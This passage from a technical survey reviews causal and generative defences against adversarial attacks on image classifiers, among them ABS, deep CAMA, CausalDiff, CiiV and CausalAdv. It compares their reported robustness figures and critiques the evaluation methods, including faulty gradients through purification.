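The limit for the original version is larger by a factor of half the number of possible combinations. With five attributes of ten values each, that factor is 50,000.

This compares two upper limits, and a model can do much better than its limit. The guarantee also relies on a strong assumption about the detectors. The measured change can never exceed 1, so with five attributes the guarantee is informative only if η is below about 0.139. An attack then can't multiply any attribute's probability by more than about 1.15. Detectors that meet this condition are already quite robust, and the loss Chen and Zhao used to train theirs doesn't enforce the condition.

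In Chen and Zhao's experiments, the robust version did much better than the alternatives on some datasets. One task was to add up five handwritten digits placed side by side, with each digit as an attribute. When a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.11, or about 28/255, targeted a single digit, the original version's accuracy fell below 40% and the robust version's stayed above 80%. An ordinary concept bottleneck model did worse than both. With a radius of 2, the robust version's advantage was clearest when the attack targeted at most two digits, and it tended to shrink when the attack targeted more. Chen and Zhao also increased the radius to 5, so that every class included every combination. The model's output then no longer depended on the image, so the attack had no effect, and accuracy was 29.9% with or without it.

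The tests favoured the method in two ways. Chen and Zhao allowed only combinations of attributes that kept the classes three to five attributes apart, but real classes are often closer together. Their attacker also tried to make chosen attributes wrong rather than change the final label. An attacker who knew the grouping would aim for the nearest group of another class and use the perturbation budget to change only as many attributes as needed to reach it.

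On real traffic signs, attacking one attribute also damaged the others. Every diamond-shaped sign in the data was white, so the colour detector may have learned to look for a diamond, and an attack on the shape could therefore also change the detected colour. The robust version had no clear advantage over the original on these signs, and both lost most of their lead over the other models as the attack budget grew. Adversarial training of the detectors reduced the damage to other attributes and improved both versions.

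A developer using this kind of voting should therefore choose attributes so that every pair of classes differs in at least three of them, because the model can't correct any mistake if two classes differ in only one or two. The detectors also need different weaknesses, because extra attributes add no protection if one perturbation can reverse the outputs of all their detectors.

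## Modelling how the causes produce the image

Most of the classifiers described so far compute the label from the pixels, against the causal direction of most image tasks. A generative classifier follows that direction. It models which pictures each class produces, and then picks the class under which the given picture is most probable. Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)

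Here p(x | y) is the probability that class y produces picture x, and p(y) is the share of pictures that belong to class y. The last term, p(x), is the same for every class, so it does not affect which class is most probable.

Suppose a picture is four times as probable for a cow as for a gull. If the two animals are equally common, the probability of "cow" is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. On a coast where only 10% of the animals are cows, it is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%. Only p(y) changes, and the model of how cows produce pictures stays the same. Schölkopf and colleagues use weather stations to describe this practical benefit of modelling in the causal direction.

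A model of how the causes produce the image can still learn spurious features. In the earlier collection of cows and gulls, 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the gulls on sand, so a model of cow pictures learns the grass too. Suppose a cow on sand has a shape that is five times as probable for a cow as for a gull. The sand is nine times as probable for a gull, so the odds are 9 to 5 in favour of gull and the model misclassifies the cow. To avoid this, the model needs a separate variable for the background that can vary independently of the class.

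### Analysis by synthesis on handwritten digits

Handwritten digits are simple enough for a direct model of p(x | y) to work well. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, built a classifier that recognises a digit by trying to draw it, which they call analysis by synthesis (ABS). It has one variational autoencoder for each of the ten digits. This is a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses a picture into a short latent code, and a decoder that draws a picture from such a code. The score of class y for picture x is

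ℓ_y(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_y(z) − x‖₂² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ]

where G_y(z) is the picture that the decoder for class y draws from the code z. The constant σ sets how much deviation counts as ordinary noise, and the penalty grows as the code becomes less typical.

The encoder could supply a good code at once, but it is an ordinary network that an attacker could fool. Schott and colleagues therefore use the encoders only in training. At test time the classifier searches for the best code:

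1. For each digit, try 8,000 random codes and keep the one with the best score.
2. Improve that code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. Compare the ten scores. A small constant added for every class makes the answer close to "any of the ten" if none of the drawings fits.

This design limits the effect of a small perturbation. For example, ignoring the penalty, if the best "3" the model can draw is at an ℓ2 distance of 4 from the picture and the best "8" is at 7, a perturbation of length 1 can move the picture at most 1 further from the "3" and 1 closer to the "8". The attacker therefore needs a perturbation of length at least (7 − 4)/2 = 1.5 to change the answer. This holds whatever weights the decoders have, whereas an ordinary network can amplify a small change from layer to layer. With the penalty included, Schott and colleagues calculated an average guaranteed distance of 0.69 over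 the test images. The calculation assumes that the search finds the best possible drawing, which they think it very nearly does.

The model was tested against many attacks, and the most successful one was kept for each image. The table gives the model's accuracy against perturbations within a fixed budget and, in brackets, the median size of the smallest perturbation that worked. In the last column, the attacker may change only a limited number of pixels, but each by any amount.

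| Model | Clean accuracy | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% (1.1) | 0% (0.08) | 19% (9) |
| Ordinary network, pixels rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 3% (0.9) | 64% (0.34) | 38% (11) |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 35% (1.4) | 88% (0.34) | 0% (4) |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% (2.3) | 8% (0.23) | 78% (22) |
| ABS, pixels rounded to 0 or 1 | 99.0% | 39% (1.3) | 77% (0.44) | 82% (36) |

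Adversarial training did well only under the norm it was trained for. It did worse than no defence when the attacker could change a few pixels freely. ABS is weak against attacks that change every pixel by a limited amount, because its score measures ℓ2 distance. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 length of 8.4, far more than the 1.5 allowed in the ℓ2 test.

Rounding the pixels fixes this on MNIST because the digits are almost purely black and white, so an attacker has to move most pixels by about 0.5 to change their rounded values. With rounding, even an ordinary network reaches 64%. Photographs have many intermediate values, and rounding them to black and white would destroy much of the picture. The strong ℓ∞ result for the rounded version is therefore little evidence of how well it would work on other kinds of images.

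The finding most relevant to this defence is that most successful attacks on ABS moved the digit towards the boundary that people perceive between two classes, so that a 4 began to look like a 9, for instance. The attacker had to change something that matters to the label, which is what a defence based on human-interpretable features should achieve. In contrast, the altered digits that fooled the ordinary network were almost indistinguishable from the originals, and those that fooled the adversarially trained network had clearly visible changes that made little sense to a person. Schott and colleagues support this comparison with example pictures, so it is a judgement by eye. They also adjusted random noise to try to make each model at least 90% confident in a particular digit. This produced unrecognisable images for the ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but ABS never reached that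 confidence.

The usual attacks need gradients, which are hard to get through the search, so ABS is hard to attack for a reason unrelated to its features. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may give the model an unfair advantage. They estimated gradients by changing pixels slightly and recording the change in output, and they used attacks that need only the predicted label. They also designed an attack for ABS that moves the picture 1% at a time towards the model's best drawing of another digit. Accuracy within the ℓ2 budget was 85% under this attack and 83% under a general-purpose attack with estimated gradients. Since the specialised attack was not the strongest, a better one may well be possible.

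The larger obstacle is the modelling. ABS compares each picture with at least 80,000 drawings, and in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10 it classified only 54% of the unaltered images correctly.

### A separate variable for the manipulation

ABS has one code for everything about a digit apart from its class. A person would separate the writer's style from what happened to the picture afterwards, such as a shift or added noise. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, build this separation into a model called deep CAMA, short for "causal manipulation augmented". Three causes produce the image: the class Y, the manipulation M, which covers whatever an outsider can change, and Z, which covers the remaining causes, such as writing style. In the image version they are independent of each other:

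p(x, y, z, m) = p(y) · p(z) · p(m) · p(x | y, z, m)

An attack is then an intervention on M. It changes the image but not how the digit and the writer's style affect it, so a model that has learned those two mechanisms should only have to learn the new manipulation.

On unaltered training images, the model applies the intervention do(m = 0). No arrow leads into M in this diagram, so setting it has the same effect as observing it. Training maximises a lower limit on the log-probability of each picture and its label:

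average over z of log [ p(x | y, z, m = 0) · p(y) · p(z) / q(z | x, y, m = 0) ]

An encoder produces q, an estimate of which styles could have produced the image. If the training set also contains manipulated images, a second encoder infers M from the image. The developer needs to know which images were manipulated, but not how. To classify a new image, the model infers M, tries each class with several sampled styles, and picks the class that makes the image most probable.

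Zhang, Zhang and Li show that M and Z can separate as intended. They trained the model on centred and shifted digits, then had it redraw shifted digits with m = 0. The digits moved back to the centre and kept their identity. Ordinary networks trained on vertical shifts got worse at recognising horizontally shifted digits, but deep CAMA did not.

The model can also adapt after training to unlabelled test pictures with an unknown manipulation. It updates only the parts of the network that handle M, to make these pictures more probable under the model, and keeps the parts for class and style fixed. For shifted digits, 1% of the manipulated test set was enough. Without this fine-tuning, deep CAMA was only slightly better than an ordinary network on shifted digits, and Zhang, Zhang and Li claim no more than competitive performance in that case.

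Deep CAMA trained on unaltered digits was much more accurate than an ordinary network under fast gradient sign method and PGD attacks, and fine-tuning added another 20 to 40 percentage points. It was also more robust at classifying CIFAR-10 images as airplanes or frogs, although its clean accuracy was 88.85%, compared with 95.60% for an ordinary network. Fine-tuning usually added 5 to 8 points to its accuracy under attack on this task.

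These gains from fine-tuning were measured under favourable conditions. In the attack experiments, the model adapted to the entire set of attacked test images before giving its final answers, whereas a real classifier may have to answer the first attacked image it receives. The airplane-and-frog test used the same adversarial examples to measure accuracy before and after fine-tuning, so the attacker did not respond to the adapted model.

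The diagram also fits deliberate attacks poorly. An attacker using PGD chooses the perturbation based on the correct class and the network, so M depends on Y. Zhang, Zhang and Li acknowledge that their design excludes such attacks, and that these may not be valid manipulations in their sense, since they could change the true class.

On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, models of this type had less than 50% clean accuracy. *CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later included deep CAMA in a comparison on all ten classes. It classified 32.19% of the unaltered images correctly and 3.38% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The second figure is limited evidence about the causal diagram, because the model misclassified about two thirds of the images even without an attack. But the attack also made it misclassify about nine in ten of the images it had classified correctly.

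### Letting an ordinary network find the features

Features that an ordinary network has already extracted can make such a model work on photographs. In *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024) feed the original picture and the output of a middle layer of VGG-16 to a generative classifier with the same variables Y, Z and M. They train the classifier on unaltered images with m = 0 and let it infer M at test time. For each class, the classifier has to account for both the picture and the extracted features.

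This raised clean accuracy to 92.48% on CIFAR-10 and 70.11% on CIFAR-100. Under the fast gradient sign method, the model lost less than 10 points. Under PGD with 30 steps, it kept more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.05 and about 50% at 0.1, better than deep CAMA and the other generative classifiers in the comparison.

It is hard to tell how strong these results are. Zhao and colleagues give the norm for PGD as ℓ2, and if that is right, even their largest budget of 0.2 is well below the usual 0.5. But plain VGG-16 fell below 20% accuracy at budgets under 0.05, which would be surprising for such a small ℓ2 attack, so the scale may be different. The preprint has no AutoAttack results and leaves attacks that don't use gradients to future work. Those attacks matter here because the classifier samples M and Z at random, which can make gradients noisy and PGD less effective. Zhao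 and colleagues claim robustness to "diverse white-box adversarial attacks" in the abstract of the version published in *Machine Learning* (2025), but a white-box attack can also fail because of misleading gradients.

The design also reintroduces a fragile feature detector, because it uses a VGG-16 network that had only ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues found that taking features from a deeper layer improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness. On Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy was 47.34% for the shallow version and 69.35% for the deep one, but the preprint reports no attacks on that dataset.

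They also conclude that interpretability and robustness go together, but two of their three measures of interpretability are measures of robustness. A model counts as more interpretable if an attacker needs a larger perturbation or more steps to fool it, so the correlation follows partly from the definition. For the third measure, they replaced the 30% of pixels with the most influence on the output, retrained the model and recorded how much accuracy it lost. A larger loss suggests that those pixels mattered. The shallow version scored highest, at 0.74, but deep CAMA (0.25) and another generative classifier (0.43) scored below plain VGG-16 (0.48). None of the three measures tests whether a person can name what the model relies on.

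### CausalDiff

Diffusion models offer another way to handle photographs because they generate far better pictures than variational autoencoders, but a good generator does not by itself make a classifier robust. In the comparison by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, a generative classifier built on a diffusion model had a clean accuracy of 95.04% and a robust accuracy of zero. The earlier argument about distances applied to ABS because its score depends directly on the distance to the best drawing. It need not apply to a more flexible model of p(x | y), whose output can change abruptly between two pictures that look the same.

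CausalDiff divides the causes of a picture into two codes, S and Z. S holds whatever causes the label, such as a horse's eyes, ears and mouth, and Z holds the rest, such as the colour of its coat and the background. A "causal feature" in CausalDiff is therefore a hidden cause of the label, whereas in deep CAMA the class itself is a cause of the picture.

An encoder proposes s and z for each training picture, a diffusion network reconstructs the picture with their help, and a small classifier predicts the label from s alone. In the diffusion network, z rescales the activations and s shifts them. The training loss has four parts:

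loss = α · average of ‖ε̂(x_t, t, s, z) − ε‖² + γ · CE(s, y) + η · I(S; Z) + λ · KL( p(s, z | x) ‖ q(s, z) )

- The first part measures reconstruction. Training adds noise ε to the picture, at a level t, and the diffusion network estimates that noise (ε̂) from the noisy picture x_t and the two codes. The codes help only if they describe the picture well.
- CE is the usual classification loss for predicting the label from s.
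- I(S; Z) is an estimate of the information that the two codes share. It is zero if knowing one tells nothing about the other.
- The last part keeps the codes close to a simple distribution q, such as a standard normal one, which limits how much detail they can carry.

The weights α, γ, η and λ are 1, 0.01, 0.00001 and 0.01. At test time, CausalDiff classifies a picture in three steps.

1. **Purification.** The model changes the picture itself in five gradient steps, so that the diffusion network, now without s and z, finds it more probable. This should remove most of the attacker's perturbation.
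2. **Factor inference.** The encoder proposes s and z for the purified picture. Ten further gradient steps adjust them so that the diffusion network reconstructs the picture as well as possible.
3. **Classification.** The small classifier predicts the label from the adjusted s and ignores z.

The table compares the full method with reduced versions of it and with other defences on CIFAR-10, using figures from Zhang and colleagues. StAdv attacks by moving pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The robust diffusion classifier purifies the picture and then picks the class for which a diffusion model assigns the picture the highest probability, without separating S from Z.

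| Method | Clean | AutoAttack, ℓ∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack, ℓ2, 0.5 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalDiff | 90.23% | 83.01% | 86.33% | 89.84% |
| CausalDiff without purification | 91.21% | 69.14% | 84.96% | 91.21% |
| Purification and a standard classifier, without factor inference | 83.20% | 74.61% | 75.59% | 82.23% |
| CausalDiff's encoder and classifier only | 91.99% | 0.00% | 0.00% | – |
| Robust diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |
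| Best ℓ∞ adversarial training in the comparison | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |

The 83.01% is more than nine points above the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench. If it holds up, it is the strongest result for any defence in this family.

Among the reduced versions, purification with a standard classifier has higher robust accuracy at 8/255 than the causal part alone (74.61% against 69.14%), so much of the protection doesn't depend on finding the causes of the label. Combining the two raises robust accuracy 8.4 points above purification alone and restores the clean accuracy that purification loses.

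The term meant to separate S from Z seems to contribute less. Without purification, robust accuracy rose from 65.04% with η set to zero to 69.14% with the best setting, a gain of about four points, or about 21 pictures if this test used 512 images. An earlier purification method with the same type of diffusion model reached 53.32%. Zhang and colleagues reached 74.61%, and they attribute the improvement mainly to using only low noise levels. Separation helped more on artificial data that they generated from their own diagram, which is the best case for such a method because the diagram is correct by construction. Under the strongest attack on these data, a model with two separate codes kept 71.8% accuracy, compared with 61.4% for a model with one shared code.

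The paper's headline figures average different kinds of tests. The 86.39% for CIFAR-10 is the mean of the three attack columns. CausalDiff leads adversarial training by 38.5 points on this average, but about 29 of those come from StAdv, an attack that adversarial training was not designed for. At 8/255 the lead is 12 points. For German traffic signs, the 82.62% average includes a test with artificial fog, which is not an attack. CausalDiff scored 86.13% on the foggy signs and 80.86% under AutoAttack with either norm. The best adversarially trained model scored 74.78% under the ℓ∞ attack and 80.47% under the ℓ2 attack, so the two were nearly equal under ℓ2.

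On CIFAR-100, CausalDiff's accuracy under attack was 56.25%, compared with 53.12% for the robust diffusion classifier, but its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 65.62% compared with 80.47%. It is also slow, taking about five seconds per image on a professional graphics card, roughly 450 times as long as an ordinary large network.

### Whether anyone can name what S contains

The main evidence that S holds the right content is Zhang and colleagues' plot of the codes for 5,000 correctly classified test pictures. They made it with t-SNE, a method designed to place similar codes close together on a plane. The S codes formed one cluster per class, with some overlap between dogs, cats and birds, while the Z codes did not group by class.

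Training pushes S to predict the label, so one would expect such clusters whatever S contains. An ordinary classifier's last layer also groups pictures by class. Leaving out the misclassified pictures makes the clusters look even cleaner.

Zhang and colleagues also had the model generate pictures from S or Z alone. From a photograph of a brown horse's head, the picture generated from S showed something like a generic horse, while the one from Z kept details such as the colour. This is better evidence that S captures the idea of a class. But no single number in the code stands for a mane or hooves, so nobody can check whether the model detected hooves in a given picture, or correct it as a radiologist can correct a concept bottleneck.

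S could also contain a spurious feature. In the cow-and-gull collection, grass predicts the label, so the classification loss rewards the encoder for putting the grass into S, and the third part of the loss discourages storing it in Z as well. The diagram includes no common cause of the background and the class, and nothing in the loss distinguishes the grass from the hooves. Zhang and colleagues cite other researchers' theorem that such factors can be recovered under mild conditions. A developer would have to check that the data meet those conditions, and a confounder is an obvious reason they might not. Swapping the backgrounds would test more directly whether S contains a spurious feature.

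### Computing gradients through the defence

CausalDiff's robust accuracy is weak evidence of robustness if AutoAttack used poor gradients. The appendix says the attack passed gradients through the entire process, including purification, factor inference and classification, but doesn't explain how. The details matter because purification and factor inference themselves consist of gradient steps.

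One purification step has the form

x′ = x − r · ∇ₓE(x)

where E is the diffusion network's error and r the step size. To find out how a change in x affects x′, the attacker has to differentiate a gradient, which takes second derivatives. Software often leaves these out unless somebody asks for them. The attack then runs without any error message, but it treats the correction as fixed, as if purification would subtract the same thing from every picture.

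Suppose a picture can change in 100 independent directions, the classifier is equally sensitive to all of them, and purification removes changes in 99 of them. An ℓ2 attacker without the second derivatives spreads the budget evenly, so only a tenth of the perturbation's length survives. With correct gradients, the attacker puts the whole budget into the one direction that survives, which makes the attack ten times as strong. The same problem arises when factor inference adjusts s and z.

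Errors of this kind have distorted earlier results for purification defences. In *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu examined these defences, which use a diffusion model to clean a picture before an ordinary network classifies it. The best-known one, DiffPure, adds noise to the picture and then removes it in many small steps. Kassis and colleagues dispute the usual argument for DiffPure, which is that its output must be a natural picture whatever the attacker did. The diffusion model is also a neural network, and they argue that a standard attack with correct gradients makes it produce pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

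They found several faults in the software that other researchers had used for such attacks. Some attacks averaged too few random runs to get a reliable gradient. In others, rounding made the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Some defences use the original picture to guide the cleaning. For these, earlier code ignored the gradients that pass through the guidance, which require second derivatives.

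Kassis and colleagues also count successes differently. Purification is random, so the same picture can get a different label each time. If an attacked picture has a 10% chance of being misclassified on each attempt, the defence will usually look successful after one attempt, but the chance of at least one error in ten attempts is 65%. So they report the share of pictures that the defence classifies correctly in all ten attempts, and the share that it classifies correctly in a majority of the ten. The table covers CIFAR-10 at 8/255. GDMP is a guided variant of DiffPure, and DiffAttack is other researchers' attack on purification.

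| Defence | DiffAttack, earlier gradients, all ten correct | DiffAttack, corrected gradients, all ten correct | AutoAttack, corrected gradients, all ten correct | AutoAttack, corrected gradients, majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 33.79% | 15.63% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | 37.70% | 3.91% | 7.03% | 16.80% |

The first two columns use the same attack and the same way of counting, so the difference between them is mostly due to the gradients. When Kassis and colleagues tested each attacked picture only once, as most earlier papers had done, DiffPure kept 48.05% accuracy, compared with 62.11% in previous work. Counting ten attempts instead of one therefore changes the result about as much as correcting the gradients does.

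MimicDiffusion's accuracy dropped the most. It generates a new picture from pure noise, using the original only as guidance, and its published robust accuracy was over 92%. When the attack used gradients through the guidance, MimicDiffusion classified fewer than 5% of the pictures correctly in all 128 attempts, and the majority vote was right for about 26% to 28%. Kassis and colleagues also tried smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels, limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. These reduced the majority-vote accuracy of DiffPure and GDMP on CIFAR-10 to 3.13% or less, though this isn't comparable with results at 8/255.

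Their main results cover DiffPure, GDMP and MimicDiffusion but not CausalDiff, so they neither confirm nor refute the 83.01%, which comes from an attack run by CausalDiff's developers. The drop for other methods can't be used to predict how far CausalDiff would fall, because its purification works differently and its classifier takes S as input instead of pixels. AutoAttack includes one attack that needs no gradients, which gives some protection against misleading gradients, but such attacks are less efficient and random outputs make them harder to run.

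There are still reasons for doubt. Zhang and colleagues report 88.48% for CausalDiff under a second attack, which replaces hard-to-differentiate steps with simpler ones and averages over 20 random runs. Their table for this attack lists GDMP at 76.22%, but Kassis and colleagues measured 19.53% with correct gradients, even when they tested each picture only once. The StAdv result is also a warning sign, because the attack left the accuracy of CausalDiff without purification at exactly the clean level of 91.21%. The model may be very robust to StAdv, or the attack may have lacked a useful gradient.

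One check that takes fairly little compute is to create adversarial examples for the encoder and its classifier, then give them to CausalDiff without purification. AutoAttack reduces the encoder's accuracy to zero. Factor inference starts from the encoder's output and takes only ten steps, with a learning rate of 0.00001, so it may not move s very far. If CausalDiff's accuracy falls well below 69.14%, the published attack missed perturbations that were easy to find.

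## Suppressing non-causal features without naming them

CausalDiff tries to identify the causes of the label without human annotations, but it needs a diffusion model and several seconds per picture. An approach that takes less computation is to train a fairly ordinary classifier and use an idea from causal inference to discourage it from relying on unstable features. Because no annotations mark features such as grass as irrelevant, this approach needs some other sign that a feature is not causal, such as how the feature behaves when part of the picture is hidden. The methods below differ mainly in the sign they use.

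### Instrumental variables

Three of these methods borrow a tool from economics. Suppose a quantity y depends on x and on a confounder c that nobody can observe:

y = 2x + 3c

The aim is to find the effect of x on y, which is 2. The confounder c also influences x, so x and c tend to rise together, and comparing ordinary cases mixes their effects. For example, if x = c + b, where b and c are independent and have the same variance, a line fitted to many pairs of x and y has a slope of 3.5.

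Now suppose something from outside moves x from 1 to 2 while c stays at 1. Then y goes from 5 to 7, and dividing the change in y by the change in x gives (7 − 5)/(2 − 1) = 2, which is the correct slope, found without observing c. Economists call the source of such a change an instrumental variable, or instrument.

Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, explain the idea with the economist David Card's study of how education affects earnings. Ability and family background may influence both, so Card used how close people lived to a college as an instrument. Living closer affects how much education people get but presumably has no direct effect on what they earn.

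An instrument must be independent of the confounder, and it must influence y only through x. If the push in the example also raised c from 1 to 2, y would go from 5 to 10 and the estimated slope would be 5. Data alone usually can't prove both conditions, so researchers have to argue for them from what they know about the instrument.

Applying this to a classifier raises a further problem, because y is then usually the network's own output. The network computes that output from the picture alone, so no hidden c affects it from outside, and anyone with access to the network can measure a pixel's effect by changing the pixel. Nobody knows which pixel patterns have a stable link to the class, and an instrument for the network's output doesn't reveal that. In practice, these methods penalise a network for responding in certain ways to a chosen disturbance, which can help if the disturbance affects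 unwanted features more than wanted ones.

### Masks modelled on the retina

People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, where the retina has the most receptors. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (Tang, Tao and Zhang, 2021) imitates this with masks that keep the pixels near a chosen centre and randomly drop some of those further away. Its method, CiiV, uses nine centres per picture and treats the mask as an instrumental variable.

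They assume that the output due to causal features grows in proportion to α, the share of the picture that the mask keeps, because a larger share shows more of the object's outline. The contribution of non-causal patterns is assumed not to grow in this way. For a picture x under masks i and j, the extra term in the training loss is:

L = Σ over pairs of masks of ‖ αⱼ · F(xᵢ) − αᵢ · F(xⱼ) ‖

Here F denotes the features the network computes before its final layer. Suppose the causal features would contribute 10 if the whole picture were visible, and an unwanted pattern always contributes 1. If the masks keep 40% and 20% of the picture, the outputs are 4 + 1 = 5 and 2 + 1 = 3, and the loss is |0.2 × 5 − 0.4 × 3| = 0.2. Without the unwanted pattern, the outputs would be 4 and 2, and the loss would be zero.

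The real masks hide much less than the masks in this example. Under the published formula, a mask on a 32 × 32 picture keeps roughly three quarters of the pixels furthest from its centre. The values of α are nearly equal as a result, so the loss mostly penalises features that differ between two masked copies of a picture.

CiiV also adds a lot of randomness. Before masking, it randomly shifts the brightness by up to 0.9, nearly 30 times an attacker's budget of 8/255, and averages three such versions.

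The table gives Tang and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at 8/255. Randomised smoothing here uses ten noisy copies of each test image.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.42% | 0.0% | 74.53% | 0.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 83.44% | 40.10% | 54.63% | 18.50% |
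| CiiV's masks and noise without its loss | – | – | 61.88% | 18.32% |
| CiiV | 86.89% | 43.23% | 58.88% | 23.05% |
| Adversarial | 83.94% | 43.18% | 56.48% | 20.04% |
| CiiV and adversarial | 81.35% | 54.21% | 51.73% | 32.01% |

On CIFAR-10, CiiV matched adversarial training without using any adversarial examples, and combining the two methods added 11 points. On mini-ImageNet, which has larger images and 100 classes, CiiV scored 8.73%, compared with 13.52% for adversarial training and 19.30% for the combination.

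Most of CiiV's robustness comes from the masks and noise. On CIFAR-100 they gave 18.32% on their own, and the causal loss added 4.73 points. Randomised smoothing, which has no causal diagram, came within about three points of CiiV on CIFAR-10. The amount of averaging mattered more than the causal loss. CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.25% with one random version of each picture instead of three, and 37.87% with five.

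The noise may mask the attacker's perturbation, or it may only make the gradients too noisy for the attack to use. Tang and colleagues ran several checks for misleading gradients. Single-step attacks did less damage than PGD, gradient-free attacks did less still, even with a budget of 16/255, and accuracy under PGD fell to zero as the budget grew. But they don't describe averaging the attack's gradients over many random draws, which is the usual way to attack a randomised defence.

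Two of the CiiV paper's own results suggest that its figures for CiiV are too high. With many more PGD steps, the adversarially trained networks were more robust than CiiV. CiiV also kept 82.48% accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, while Ganz and colleagues measured only 60.82% for a ResNet-18 trained specifically against ℓ2 attacks.

The mask meets one condition for an instrument because it is chosen without looking at the picture and is therefore independent of the picture's contents. The other condition is harder to defend, because a mask hides non-causal patterns as well as causal ones. Tang and colleagues describe the non-causal patterns as local, so that some masks capture them and others miss them, but their equation treats the contribution of these patterns as constant.

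CiiV therefore selects features by how they are spread over the picture. Grass fills much of a cow photograph and remains visible under every mask, while a hoof is small and can lose many of its pixels. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes only fragile patterns and would leave a meaningful confounder, such as the keyboard that usually sits next to a monitor. They consider this harmless because an attacker isn't allowed to add or erase a keyboard. But an attacker doesn't need to if a small perturbation can make the network's keyboard detector fail.

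### Noise inside the network

Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, move the instrument from the picture to the network's last layer. They start from an information bottleneck, a form of training that keeps what a network's internal code says about the label and discards other information about the picture. The version they use gives each picture a range of possible codes, so it can draw several random codes for the same picture. Their loss is:

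loss = −I(Z; Y) + α · I(Z; X) + β · Σ over pairs of | wᵢ − wⱼ |

Here I is shared information, Z is the code, Y is the label and X is the picture. The last term is the causal part. Each wᵢ is the change in output caused by one draw of random noise, divided by the strength of that noise. If noise of strength 0.1 raises an output by 0.3 and noise of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.4, the two values of wᵢ are 3 and 2, and the penalty is β times 1.

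This noise is a better instrument than the mask, because it is independent of the picture and affects the output only through the code. But the method needs a loss that distinguishes content from style, and this one does not. If the code contains features for both hooves and grass, the noise disturbs both, and the penalty makes the output respond evenly to both. The resulting network is smoother and may well be harder to attack.

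On MNIST, under PGD with a budget of 50/255, the causal term raised accuracy from 38.98% to 53.71%. The bottleneck alone reached 41.84% at its best setting, so the term adds about 12 points in the fairest comparison. A much larger β reduced accuracy to 20.49%.

The method was much less robust than adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With AlexNet, an old and fairly simple image network, its accuracy under PGD was 35.89%, compared with 61.20% for adversarial training, though its clean accuracy was higher (91.76% against 85.39%). Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 28.7%, compared with 26.33% for CiiV and 18.60% for the bottleneck without the causal term. Hua and colleagues also tested CiiV on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy under attack was 18.34% with a ResNet-34, lower than the 23.05% CiiV's developers reported for the smaller ResNet-18.

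Even these modest figures may be too high. An attack computed on another network usually does much less damage than a direct one, but here the two were about equally effective, leaving accuracy at 36.02% and 35.89%. The attacker seems to have gained almost nothing from using the network's own gradients, which can be a sign that those gradients are misleading. This evidence is weak, because the indirect attack was also unusually strong against the undefended network. Hua and colleagues cite earlier work that found misleading gradients in information bottlenecks. They also acknowledge that a linear causal model describes a deep network poorly.

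### A causal diagram for adversarial training

The remaining methods train on adversarial examples and add terms to the loss based on causal arguments. *CausalAdv* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) starts from a diagram in which content and style together produce the picture, but only content determines the label. In this diagram, the perturbation depends on the picture, the label and the network's weights. This describes a deliberate attack better than deep CAMA's diagram, where the manipulation was independent of the class.

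Content and style are independent in this diagram, but they become correlated once the picture is known. Suppose a picture is a single number, the sum of its content and style. If that number is 5, a style of 2 means the content is 3, and a style of 4 means the content is 1. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting link between style and label spurious and conclude that networks are vulnerable because they rely on it too much.

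This conclusion doesn't follow from the diagram. In the example, subtracting the style is the right way to find the content, so a good classifier should take style into account. The diagram, like CausalDiff's, also omits any common cause of content and style, such as the location in the cow-and-gull collection.

The training method tries to make the relation between picture, style and label the same for attacked pictures as for ordinary ones. With CE again as the classification loss, the full loss is:

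loss = CE(h(x + δ), y) + γ · CE(h(x), y) + λ · [ CE(g(s(x + δ)), y) + β · CE(g(s(x)), y) ]

Here h is the classifier, and the style s(x) consists of the directions in the network's internal representation of the picture that h does not use. A second classifier, g, predicts the label from s(x). If γ and λ are zero, only Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training remains. A second version of CausalAdv adds the same style terms to TRADES, which trains a network to give similar outputs for a picture and its attacked copy.

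CausalAdv keeps the style features and trains the network to predict the label from them as well, even under attack. This could make the network's whole internal representation more robust, but adding a second classifier might do that without any causal interpretation.

The gains are small but fairly consistent. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 51.92% to 54.44%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.56% to 80.42%. The derivation assumes that g is linear, but these results use a neural network for g. With a linear g, accuracy under PGD was 53.36%.

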